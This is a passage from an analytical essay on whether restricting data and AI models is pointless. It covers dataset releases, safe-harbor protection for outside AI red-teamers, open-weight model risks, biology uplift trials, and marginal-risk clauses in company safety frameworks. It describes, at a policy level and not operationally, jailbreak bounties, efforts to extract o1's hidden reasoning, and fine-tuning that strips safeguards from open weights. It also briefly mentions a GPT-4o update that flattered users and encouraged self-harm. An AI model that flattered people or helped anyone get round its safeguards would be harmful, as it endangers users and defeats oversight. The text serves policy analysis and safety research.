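Other people also use the same data without any review. In 2006 two *New York Times* reporters identified a user of the internet company AOL from search records that AOL had released with code numbers instead of names. An academic with the Harvard dataset had to promise not to try to identify anyone in it. A researcher interviewed by Vitak and colleagues contrasted academics, who face "really extreme" ethics review, with "commercial guys", who face none. In their survey of 263 people who study online data, respondents tended to agree that researchers are held to a higher standard than others who use such data (an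 average of 3.88 on a five-point scale). Three-quarters of the respondents worked at research universities, so they were partly judging their own burden.

If rules bar outside researchers from studying a platform's users, the platform may be the only organisation able to study them, and it has little reason to publish unflattering results.

The main weakness of the exemption is that public data may not stay public. When Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya rechecked a sample of the tweets they had collected about the 2020 US presidential election, only 54% were still accessible. Users had withdrawn roughly a quarter of the sample, deleting about 22% and hiding or deactivating the accounts behind another 4%. Most of the other missing tweets came from accounts that Twitter had suspended. The share withdrawn by users would probably be lower for a less contentious subject. But a researcher who publishes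 such a collection keeps tweets available that people have tried to take back, and after a few years can no longer say that everyone has access to them anyway.

A dataset can also reveal more than any single post. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya cite a 2013 study that used the Facebook likes of 58,000 volunteers to predict people's sexual orientation with 88% accuracy and their political party with 85%. Someone may be happy to share publicly that they like a particular singer without knowing what a hundred such likes reveal together.

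In a later essay, *Research Ethics in the Big Data Era*, Zimmer thinks the regulation's definition of private information is hard to apply to social media. The definition depends on how much privacy people can reasonably expect, but users often misunderstand their privacy settings and companies keep changing them.

Stricter rules for researchers can also protect the trust that researchers depend on. Nissenbaum points out that patients sign consent forms they barely understand because they trust doctors and universities to look after them. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, exploited that trust when it obtained millions of Facebook users' records through a Cambridge University psychologist who had said he was collecting them for research.

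A sensible compromise would be to let researchers read and analyse public posts freely but to review any plan to republish them. Many researchers seem to hold roughly this view already. Respondents to the survey by Vitak and colleagues generally thought scraping online forums was permissible (3.98 out of 5), and agreed even more strongly that researchers should remove people from a dataset on request (4.55).

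### OkCupid and Discord

In May 2016 two Danish researchers, Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Bjerrekær, published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. The file included usernames, ages, locations and answers to questions about sex, drugs and politics. When someone on Twitter asked Kirkegaard whether he had anonymized the data, he replied that it was already public. OkCupid made a copyright complaint, and the repository hosting the file removed it within days.

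The claim of parity was stronger here than at Harvard in one respect, because people on a dating site want strangers to read their profiles. Anyone could open an account and look. However, some users had limited their profiles to people who were logged in, and the researchers had collected the data through an account. People looking for a date also read one profile at a time, but with the file, an employer or a former partner could search for a familiar username and see all of that person's answers at once, even if the person had since left the site.

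The release clearly violated contextual integrity, since people answered those questions to find a partner. Even apart from that theory, it was a mistake, because researchers looking for statistical patterns have no use for usernames. Leaving them out would have protected people with almost no loss to science. Even someone who accepts most of the parity argument could support a rule requiring their removal.

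A 2025 data release is a harder test because the researchers took more care. A team at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil published more than two billion messages from Discord, a chat service divided into communities called servers. The messages came from 3,167 servers and about 4.7 million users and covered almost ten years. The team used only servers in Discord's public directory, which anyone could join, and replaced users' names with pseudonyms. Discord objected that scraping broke its terms of service.

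The team could fairly say that everything it collected was already open to the public. The collection is useful for studying how rumours spread or how moderators deal with abuse, and most of that work could otherwise be done only inside Discord. But an ordinary Discord account can belong to at most 100 servers at a time, so no normal member sees anything close to the whole collection. The experiments with Reddit comments also suggest that the pseudonyms give only limited protection.

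On the parity view, the team could publish everything, since each message was open to anyone who joined. Under contextual integrity, the team would have to assess each server separately, because people talking about a video game expect a different audience from people talking about their depression, even if both servers are in the directory. Doing this for 3,167 servers would be a lot of work. Giving the full text only to approved researchers, and publishing the totals for everyone, would avoid most of that work and still allow most of the research.

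### The HeLa genome

That kind of controlled access is easiest to defend when no other copy exists. The US government adopted it for the HeLa genome even though much of the data was already public.

In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks without her knowledge, and she died later that year. The cells, called HeLa, were the first human cells to keep dividing indefinitely in a laboratory, and biologists worldwide still use them. In March 2013 a team at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory published the HeLa genome online. The team broke no rule, since the Common Rule, for instance, protects only living people. But a grandchild shares on average a quarter of a grandparent's DNA, so the genome also contained clues about the health of Lacks's descendants, and nobody had consulted them.

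The Lacks family objected, and the laboratory took the genome data down. By then at least 15 people had downloaded the data, according to Rebecca Skloot, who wrote a book about Lacks. Laboratories could also buy the cells and sequence them, and other scientists had already put many fragments of the genome in public databases.

In August 2013 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached an agreement with the Lacks family. Researchers now apply for access to the full HeLa genome and state what they want it for, and a six-person group that includes two members of the family reviews the applications. Approved users agree to report their results and not to contact the family. NIH could impose these terms only on scientists it funded, so it asked everyone else to follow them.

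The agreement was always a weak way to keep the genome secret, and it has become weaker as the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen from several thousand dollars in 2013 to a few hundred now. A determined person with access to a laboratory can get round it entirely. It may still stop someone who is just curious about the family's disease risks, because piecing together fragments takes skill, but nobody has measured how often it does.

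The agreement was more successful at giving the family a say. For sixty years other people had decided what to do with Lacks's cells, and now two of her relatives help decide who gets her genome. Their role does not depend on how many copies exist elsewhere. Like police officers, most biologists follow the rules, since they need grants and want journals to publish their work. Following them takes little effort, because an honest researcher fills in a form and usually gets the data.

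Thousands of other human cell lines have no such panel. NIH treated HeLa as a special case because the donor's name was widely known, so the agreement is poor evidence that every genome needs the same protection. Where the donor is anonymous and no relative has asked for a say, the only justification for controlled access would be the misuse it prevents.

### Outside testers of AI models

With commercial AI models, the parity argument supports the researchers. Anyone may open an account with a chatbot or an image generator, but the terms of service usually forbid attempts to get round the safeguards. Independent testers often have to make such attempts to find out whether the safeguards work.

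These terms bind everyone, but they are easier to enforce against researchers. A fraudster whose account is closed can open another under a false name, whereas a tester works under a real name and publishes the results, so the company knows whom to ban. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him, though other people could go on making the same pictures.

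In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) AI companies would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report what they find responsibly, and not to close their accounts for the testing. More than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed an open letter in support.

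Longpre and his co-authors suggested two ways to deal with criminals who call themselves researchers. Universities or nonprofit organisations could vouch for testers beforehand, or a company could keep suspending suspicious accounts as long as it gave reasons and allowed an independent appeal, so that it would not be the only judge. Good faith would be judged by what people did, so a person who used a weakness to defraud people would get no protection.

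Bans remained a threat after the proposal. In September 2024 OpenAI warned users who tried to make its new o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, including Marco Figueroa, who ran a programme at Mozilla that paid people for finding flaws in AI systems. A month later the US Copyright Office declined to exempt such testing from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

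Companies have since authorised some outside testing, mostly by people they choose. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to invited testers who found a general method of defeating its safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar method of getting dangerous answers about biology, but applicants had to pass a check and sign a confidentiality agreement. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes of this kind for other companies, published a standard promise for any AI developer to adopt, to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to sue over it.

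The invitations are a form of controlled access, which is probably reasonable for dangerous biology because a working method could help an attacker as soon as the tester published it. In other areas, they are a poor substitute for the safe harbor. A company is unlikely to invite somebody who wants to show that its product copies films or discriminates against job applicants, and a tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be unable to warn the public. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) again asked for legal protection, and also for a standard form for reporting flaws and a way to pass each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw.

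The argument that restrictions are pointless counts against banning testers, because an attacker can find the same weakness without telling anyone, and the company cannot fix a weakness it hasn't heard about. It doesn't show that companies should stop banning people who attack their models, since those bans probably deter some casual misusers and slow others down.

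## Why model weights and capabilities differ from stored records

An AI company can cut off a user by closing their account only because the model runs on the company's own computers. Once people can download the weights, they can run the model without an account, so anyone who wants to keep it from people who would misuse it has to act before the weights are released. Opponents of such caution often argue that whatever a model could tell a criminal is already on the internet.

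This is the equivalence form of the pointlessness argument, with the whole web as the open substitute. It is roughly right for single facts. A model and an encyclopedia will give the same melting point for lead, so withholding the model would not keep that fact from anyone. The argument is much less obviously true when someone wants help with a long and difficult task.

### What the user gets

If a man's boiler stops working, he can find the manufacturer's manual online, along with videos and arguments between plumbers. The answer is in there somewhere, but he has to find the right page, work out which plumber is talking about his kind of boiler, learn the vocabulary and notice his own mistakes. A chatbot can do much of this for him. He can send it a photograph of the display, ask what a valve is and report that the light is still flashing, and it will suggest what to try next.

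The chatbot makes the man more likely to get his boiler working, even if every fact it contains about boilers is already on the web. The earlier formula depends on his chance of success, not on the number of facts. In the Reddit experiments, too, the models' contribution was to combine comments that were already public.

A model can also be wrong, and a beginner may not notice. A manual written for the beginner's boiler at least covers the right equipment. So a model could be more or less useful to a beginner than a stored record, and this may vary by task.

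What the user gets is only one of the differences, and the others depend on how the user reaches the model:

| | Stored record | Model used through a company's service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | The same contents as every other reader | Answers fitted to the question, with corrections as the work goes on | The same as through a service |
| Can the user change it? | Only by editing a copy | Only as far as the company allows | Yes, by training it further or removing its safeguards |
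| Can the publisher see how people use it? | Rarely | Yes, from its logs | No |
| Can the publisher take it back? | Not once others have copies | Yes | Not once others have copies |

Downloaded weights differ from a stored record in the top two rows of the table and resemble one in the bottom two. This is the worst combination for preventing misuse, because the weights give users the help of a model and are as hard to recall as a leaked document.

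### Do models add anything to the internet?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the "already on the internet" claim. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests.

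The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve, but the participants had to find their own methods and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The models provided no detectable benefit on this main measure.

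However, this compares four people with five. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of any improvement.

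The people with models also got further before they failed. More of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The groups differed most on the task of growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. This matters if a real misuser has longer than eight weeks.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with access to models came to think less of them, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped. These results strongly support the view that the web is a good substitute for models, at least for learning hands-on skills.

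#### Wrong advice

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) complicates this. It reports on work by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, which later went through the same participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One popular explanation of the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by practice. If that were the whole explanation, better models would not change much.

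The analysis focused on one task, in which participants had to choose the right materials before assembling anything. Choosing them takes only a computer, so a model should help. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 finished the task, so the problem appeared to be poor manual skill. The notebooks showed that many people had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used the right one with the wrong method, leaving 29 of the 60 who could have succeeded. The 12 who finished were 41% of that group, about twice the 21% implied by the original count (12 of 56).

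Nobody can know how many of the other 31 would have failed at the bench anyway, so 41% is an optimistic figure for manual skill. Still, bad advice from the models seems to explain part of the null result, and according to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. A trial with those models might find more uplift, but nobody seems to have published one as of early November 2026.

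#### Work done at a desk

The evidence is quite different for work that needs only a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests. Ten with no scientific background answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did one coding task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

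Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with scores from experts, novices with models did better than experts with the internet. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices' involvement lowered the scores.

The internet group could look up anything online. In one set of tasks, the researchers gave every participant the published paper the problem was based on, so the models there could mainly help people understand it. Zhang and colleagues expected this to narrow the gap. The study has weaknesses, since participants knew which group they were in and a few found some of the test questions online. These probably don't explain a fourfold difference.

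The models in both studies came from about the same period, so better models do not explain the difference in their results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. If so, the laboratory trial is not evidence that models in general add nothing beyond what the internet offers, since fraud and hacking, for example, are done almost entirely on a computer.

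Results for one model are also weak evidence about another. In 2025 Anthropic tested how much its models helped people with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which surveys such trials, reports that participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, but only 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind had only eight to ten participants, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Even so, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

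It is also unclear how performance in a trial relates to harm in the world. Discussing the laboratory trial, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects, and it would like new ones every six months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently thought that a novice's lack of laboratory skill is only one of several things preventing outbreaks.

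### Changing the weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights can train the model on new examples to make it better at a chosen task, and can also remove the safeguards that the developer built in. A person who gets hold of a secret memo can read and copy it, but gets only the information its author put in it.

People want open weights in large part because they can run and modify the models themselves. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, and speakers of a language that the big companies neglect can improve the model for themselves. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and that people have adapted thousands of text models to disable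 their safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) counts hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss alone.

Tests of a model's good behaviour describe only the model as the developer released it. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's first open-weight model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure is useful to a business that wants a well-behaved assistant, but it offers little reassurance about misusers, who can alter the model.

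#### Testing the worst case

An official can judge the danger of a record by reading it, but a developer releasing model weights has to estimate what other people could turn them into. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to do this by training the model to be as dangerous as possible. For biology, the team rewarded the model for doing well on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on puzzles from security competitions.

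Even after this, gpt-oss did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. OpenAI thought gpt-oss might marginally increase what people could already do in biology with open models, but would not substantially advance it. But Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

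The experiment was a serious attempt to answer the right question, and most developers have published nothing like it, but it cannot establish an upper limit on misuse. OpenAI's staff had limited time before the release, while others can keep trying for as long as the weights exist, with better training methods and tools than OpenAI had in 2025.

#### Leaving the knowledge out

If users can remove safeguards, a developer might instead train a model that never learns the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien and co-authors did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text that might help someone create a biological threat. They then tried to undo the protection by training the models further on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (word fragments),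 more than ten times as much as models with earlier protections could withstand. The filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

The usual alternative is "unlearning", in which the developer trains a finished model to lose a skill. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Restoring a skill the model once had seems to be much easier than teaching it a new one.

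Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, also estimate that filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though the filter removed many harmless documents as well. They report that a different filter made little difference to gpt-oss, and that filtering appears to work for whole scientific fields but not for narrow topics or simple tendencies such as rudeness. They add that it may be of little use against hacking, because repairing insecure software also requires understanding what makes it insecure. Nobody knows whether much larger models, which learn more from less data, would need far stricter filters.

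O'Brien and his co-authors also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. This weakness lets public records undermine a restriction on a model. If the relevant documents are on the web, a misuser can give them to the model, or let it search for them, and recover some of what the filter removed. But he must either know which documents matter or rely on a model that wasn't trained on the subject to recognise them. Choosing the right documents is one of the main things a novice wants a model for, so the filter still hinders him.

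### What nobody can take back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and people outside the company soon found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If somebody found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone switch.

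A company that runs its own model can keep logs, ask customers to prove who they are, and investigate suspicious accounts. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this after release, and usually cannot trace a harmful use back to its source. The developer also cannot ensure that the model's output carries a label or hidden mark identifying it as machine-made.

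Safeguards on hosted models can also be bypassed, so this difference is easy to overstate. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which mostly involved commercial models from large companies, nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* update found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. However, someone who gets past a hosted model's safeguards leaves a record with a company that can close the account and fix the weakness. Once a method works on a downloaded copy of the weights, it will work on that copy indefinitely.

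#### The LLaMA leak

Controlled access to model weights can end soon after a developer shares copies, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers and officials who applied and were approved. The weights leaked a week later, on 3 March, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026). Meta tried at first to get the copies taken down. Within another week, a programmer had published software that ran the model on an ordinary laptop. On 18 July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

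In this respect, weights are like the text of *Spycatcher*. Once they are public, the capability remains available, and it makes little difference if a court orders their removal or the company changes its mind. The leaked weights even became easier to use over time, as people wrote better software for running them and published improved versions.

Meta had sent each approved applicant a complete copy of the model, so its policy depended on every one of them keeping a promise. If applicants had instead used the model on Meta's computers, a dishonest researcher could have shared a password or some answers, but not the model itself. The leak therefore doesn't show that controlled access to models can't work. Meta's later decision to open Llama 2 doesn't prove that the leak left it no choice, since the company had commercial reasons for wanting developers to build on its models.

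Unlike a secret, a capability can also become less dangerous over time. The name of a married entertainer is about as damaging to his family in the tenth year as in the first. But hardly anyone would bother to misuse the original LLaMA now, because much better models are free. The model can still do everything it could before, but the danger depends on how well other people have prepared for it. Withholding a model for a while can therefore be worthwhile even if everyone knows that an open equivalent is coming.

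### How long withholding a model buys

The gap between open and closed models has apparently shrunk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI, which found that open models trailed the best closed ones by five to 22 months, depending on the task. The *International AI Safety Report* update of November 2025 put the lag at less than a year. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated four months, and in July the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months on cyber tasks. These estimates use different tests, so they are not directly comparable, but nobody seems to think the gap is now as long as a year.

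A short lag limits what a restriction can achieve without making it pointless. Suppose a company withholds a model, and an equally capable open one appears L months later. Let h be the number of extra harms a month that people would have caused with the withheld model, beyond those they could already cause with the open models of the day. Then:

harm averted by the delay = h × L

If h is 3, a lag of four months averts 12 harms and a lag of seven months averts 21. Once the lag ends, withholding this particular model averts no further harms. Unlike the earlier formula, which described a single moment, this one accounts for p_S, the chance of success with the open substitute, rising until the substitute catches up.

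The multiplication leaves out the best reason for a delay, which is that defenders can use the time. In another invented example, a new model can find 600 unknown flaws in widely used software. If the company publishes the weights at once, attackers and defenders get the model at the same time. Suppose it instead gives the model only to defenders, who repair 100 flaws a month. If an open equivalent arrives after four months, 200 flaws remain, and if it arrives after seven, none do. The delay then continues to prevent harm after it ends, because attackers with the open model find fewer flaws to exploit.

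Real repairs take longer than this because somebody has to install them. A hospital with old equipment may still be running the faulty software a year after the fix is published, and attackers can use the published fix to work out where to look. The value of the delay in the example also depends heavily on a few months, and the UK institute's estimate is uncertain by roughly that much.

### Restricted cyber models

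Anthropic followed this reasoning in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The company judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first.

Mythos was a closed model whose weights Anthropic had no plans to publish, so the restriction concerned who could use the service. This made it much harder to get around than Meta's arrangement for LLaMA, because nobody outside the company received a copy of the weights. It also meant that outsiders had to take Anthropic's account of the danger largely on trust. A company gains some prestige from saying its model is too powerful to sell, and sceptics are right to want independent tests before accepting the claim. Restricted access also favours the large organisations a company thinks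 to invite over the volunteers who maintain much of the software everyone uses.

#### Can small open models do the same?

Some critics objected more directly that small open models, cheap enough for almost anyone to run, could already find flaws as well as the restricted ones. If this were true, L would be zero and the restriction would only have kept a good tool from honest programmers.

The claim depends heavily on the test. If the testers give a small model the few lines of code that contain a flaw and ask what is wrong, they have already done the hardest part of the search, because an attacker would have to find those lines in a program with millions.

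A test that contains only faulty code cannot measure false alarms. In an invented example, a program has 10,000 sections, 10 of which contain a serious flaw. A small model flags all 10, but it also flags 20% of the sound sections, which makes 1,998 false alarms. A stronger model flags only 8 of the 10, along with 0.1% of the sound sections, or about 10 false alarms. On a test of only the 10 faulty sections, the small model scores 100% and the stronger model 80%. On the whole program, about one in 200 of the small model's warnings is real, compared with nearly half of the stronger model's. A model that is good at finding flaws may also be poor at writing attacks that exploit them.

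These replies are good, but they don't fully answer the objection. An attacker can build software that feeds a program to a small model piece by piece, and for some kinds of flaw the software can check the model's warnings by running the program to see whether it crashes. Small models are cheap enough to run thousands of times. The attacker also needs only one flaw that works, while a defender would like to find them all. A fair test would compare the best system someone could build around an open model with the restricted model in the hands of an equally skilled person. Testing the two models on a handful of known flaws is easier but much less informative.

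#### The cost of running large weights

An attacker who finds small open models inadequate can wait for a large one, but running it costs money even if the weights are free. Beam, Reflection AI's model, has 501.3 billion parameters. It uses only 23.4 billion of them at a time, which keeps the calculations fast, but a computer normally needs to hold all of them in memory. They take up about 501 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or about 251 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, as is common. An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory.

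Running the largest open-weight models requires a server with several specialised chips and some knowledge of how to set it up. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that misuse of these models is mainly a risk from well-resourced groups. For casual misusers, the lag may therefore be longer than the estimates suggest, because they must wait until someone fits the same ability into a model that their own computers can run.

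This protection is weaker than the memory figures suggest. People can rent servers by the hour, and the cost will not deter a criminal group that expects to steal millions. Reflection AI says that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many comparable models, and other developers are working on similar savings. Most importantly, only one person has to run the weights for others to use them. A company that hosts an open model and asks its customers no questions spares them the expense of running it and the need for the skill to do so. Governments can pressure such companies, as MacCarthy proposed, but only where their laws apply.

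#### What could change the lag

The estimates of a four-to-seven-month lag come from a period when most leading closed models became available to paying customers soon after the companies finished them. Developers of open models can collect a rival model's answers and train on them. They can't easily do this with a model that only a few vetted organisations may use, so a restriction might lengthen the lag that it relies on. But it might also lead them to put more effort into the skill that the restricted model is famous for.

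Four months is an average over many tasks. An open model can match a closed one on general tests but be well behind it, or ahead of it, in the particular ability that led the company to withhold the closed model. A company deciding how long to restrict a cyber model would do better to test each new open model on that ability than to wait a set number of months.

The lag between restricted and open models also delays access only if nobody steals the withheld weights. A thief would have the restricted model without waiting for an open one to catch up, and could publish it for everyone else. A company that restricts a model to delay access therefore has to guard the weights at least as carefully as it vets users.

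## What to measure against when others have already released

When a competitor releases an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards, a company that guards its weights and vets its users has to decide whether its own safeguards still prevent anything. The answer depends largely on the baseline for measuring risk, because a model that adds a great deal of risk relative to the world of 2023 may add almost none once the competitor's model is available.

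### Two baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two baselines for comparison. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

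Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose the risk of some kind of harm starts at 100, and five companies release models one after another, each adding 10% to the risk just before its release:

| Release | Total risk | Increase since the previous release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | 10% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 121.0 | 10% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 133.1 | 10% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 146.4 | 10% | 46.4% |
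| 5 | 161.1 | 10% | 61.1% |

With a post-AI baseline, all five companies can truthfully report a 10% increase, and none has to report the combined 61%. After 20 such releases, the risk would be 6.7 times what it was at the start. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth and describes judging each open-weight release against the previous one as a slippery slope.

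A limit on the marginal risk of each release is also easy to get round. If no release may add more than 10% to the existing risk, a company with a model that would add 21% can publish a weaker version first and the full version a month later. Each release adds 10%, and the total risk still rises by 21%. The limit also allows more total risk as more companies release models. If ten companies each add 1% a month, the total grows by about 10.5% a month and more than triples in a year.

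The table leaves out anything that reduces the risk between releases. Defenders may repair software or learn to spot fraud, so the real total could grow more slowly or even fall.

A pre-AI baseline can mislead too. Suppose a sixth company releases a model that only duplicates the fifth, and everyone who might misuse it already uses the fifth. The world with this model is 61% more dangerous than the pre-AI baseline, but withholding the model wouldn't reduce that danger. The pre-AI baseline is right for a government that wants to know how dangerous AI has become. A company that wants to know what its own safeguards prevent needs the post-AI baseline, provided it checks whether misusers would switch to another company's model.

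Companies could report both figures with little extra work. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers at least state which baseline they use, and that they prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. One way would be to cap the total increase since a fixed date. In the example, a cap of 25% would permit the first two releases and stop the third. But someone would have to measure the total and decide which company must hold back, and no single company can do that for the others.

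### What company policies allow

In October 2025 Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, compared the safety frameworks that AI companies had published. These are documents in which a company says what dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will apply. Thirteen organisations had one, and at least six referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models:

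| Company | Version | Role of other models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust its security if publicly available models with similar abilities have weaker security |
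| Meta | February 2025 | It treats a model's risk as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

These clauses differ a lot in strength. Microsoft and Amazon describe how they assess a model and don't mention lowering safeguards in response to a competitor. Meta's test could excuse the most. If two companies had equally dangerous models, a terrorist could use either, so for each model, the attack might occur without it. Under a literal reading of the test, neither model would then be critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

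Anthropic justified its clause by saying that if another developer had already created a serious risk, Anthropic's own addition to that risk would be "small". It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate. OpenAI justified its clause by saying that another developer's release could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. Google DeepMind similarly said that certain safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

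OpenAI attached the most conditions. When it announced the clause, it said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' policies, marked Google DeepMind down for letting comparisons with competitors justify its decisions to deploy models.

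Other industries also measure marginal risk, but usually against a more demanding standard. A common principle in European transport requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. An AI company using one of these clauses instead compares itself with a competitor because that competitor is less careful. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

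#### Later versions

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, subject to the clause in the table. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time*, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

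Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, contains new duties for when the company relies on marginal risk. They apply if Anthropic decides that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own share is small. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

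The policy also ties some of Anthropic's own conduct to its competitors' when a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither commitment covers the situation where the pressure is greatest, when several companies are close together and some of them are careless. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

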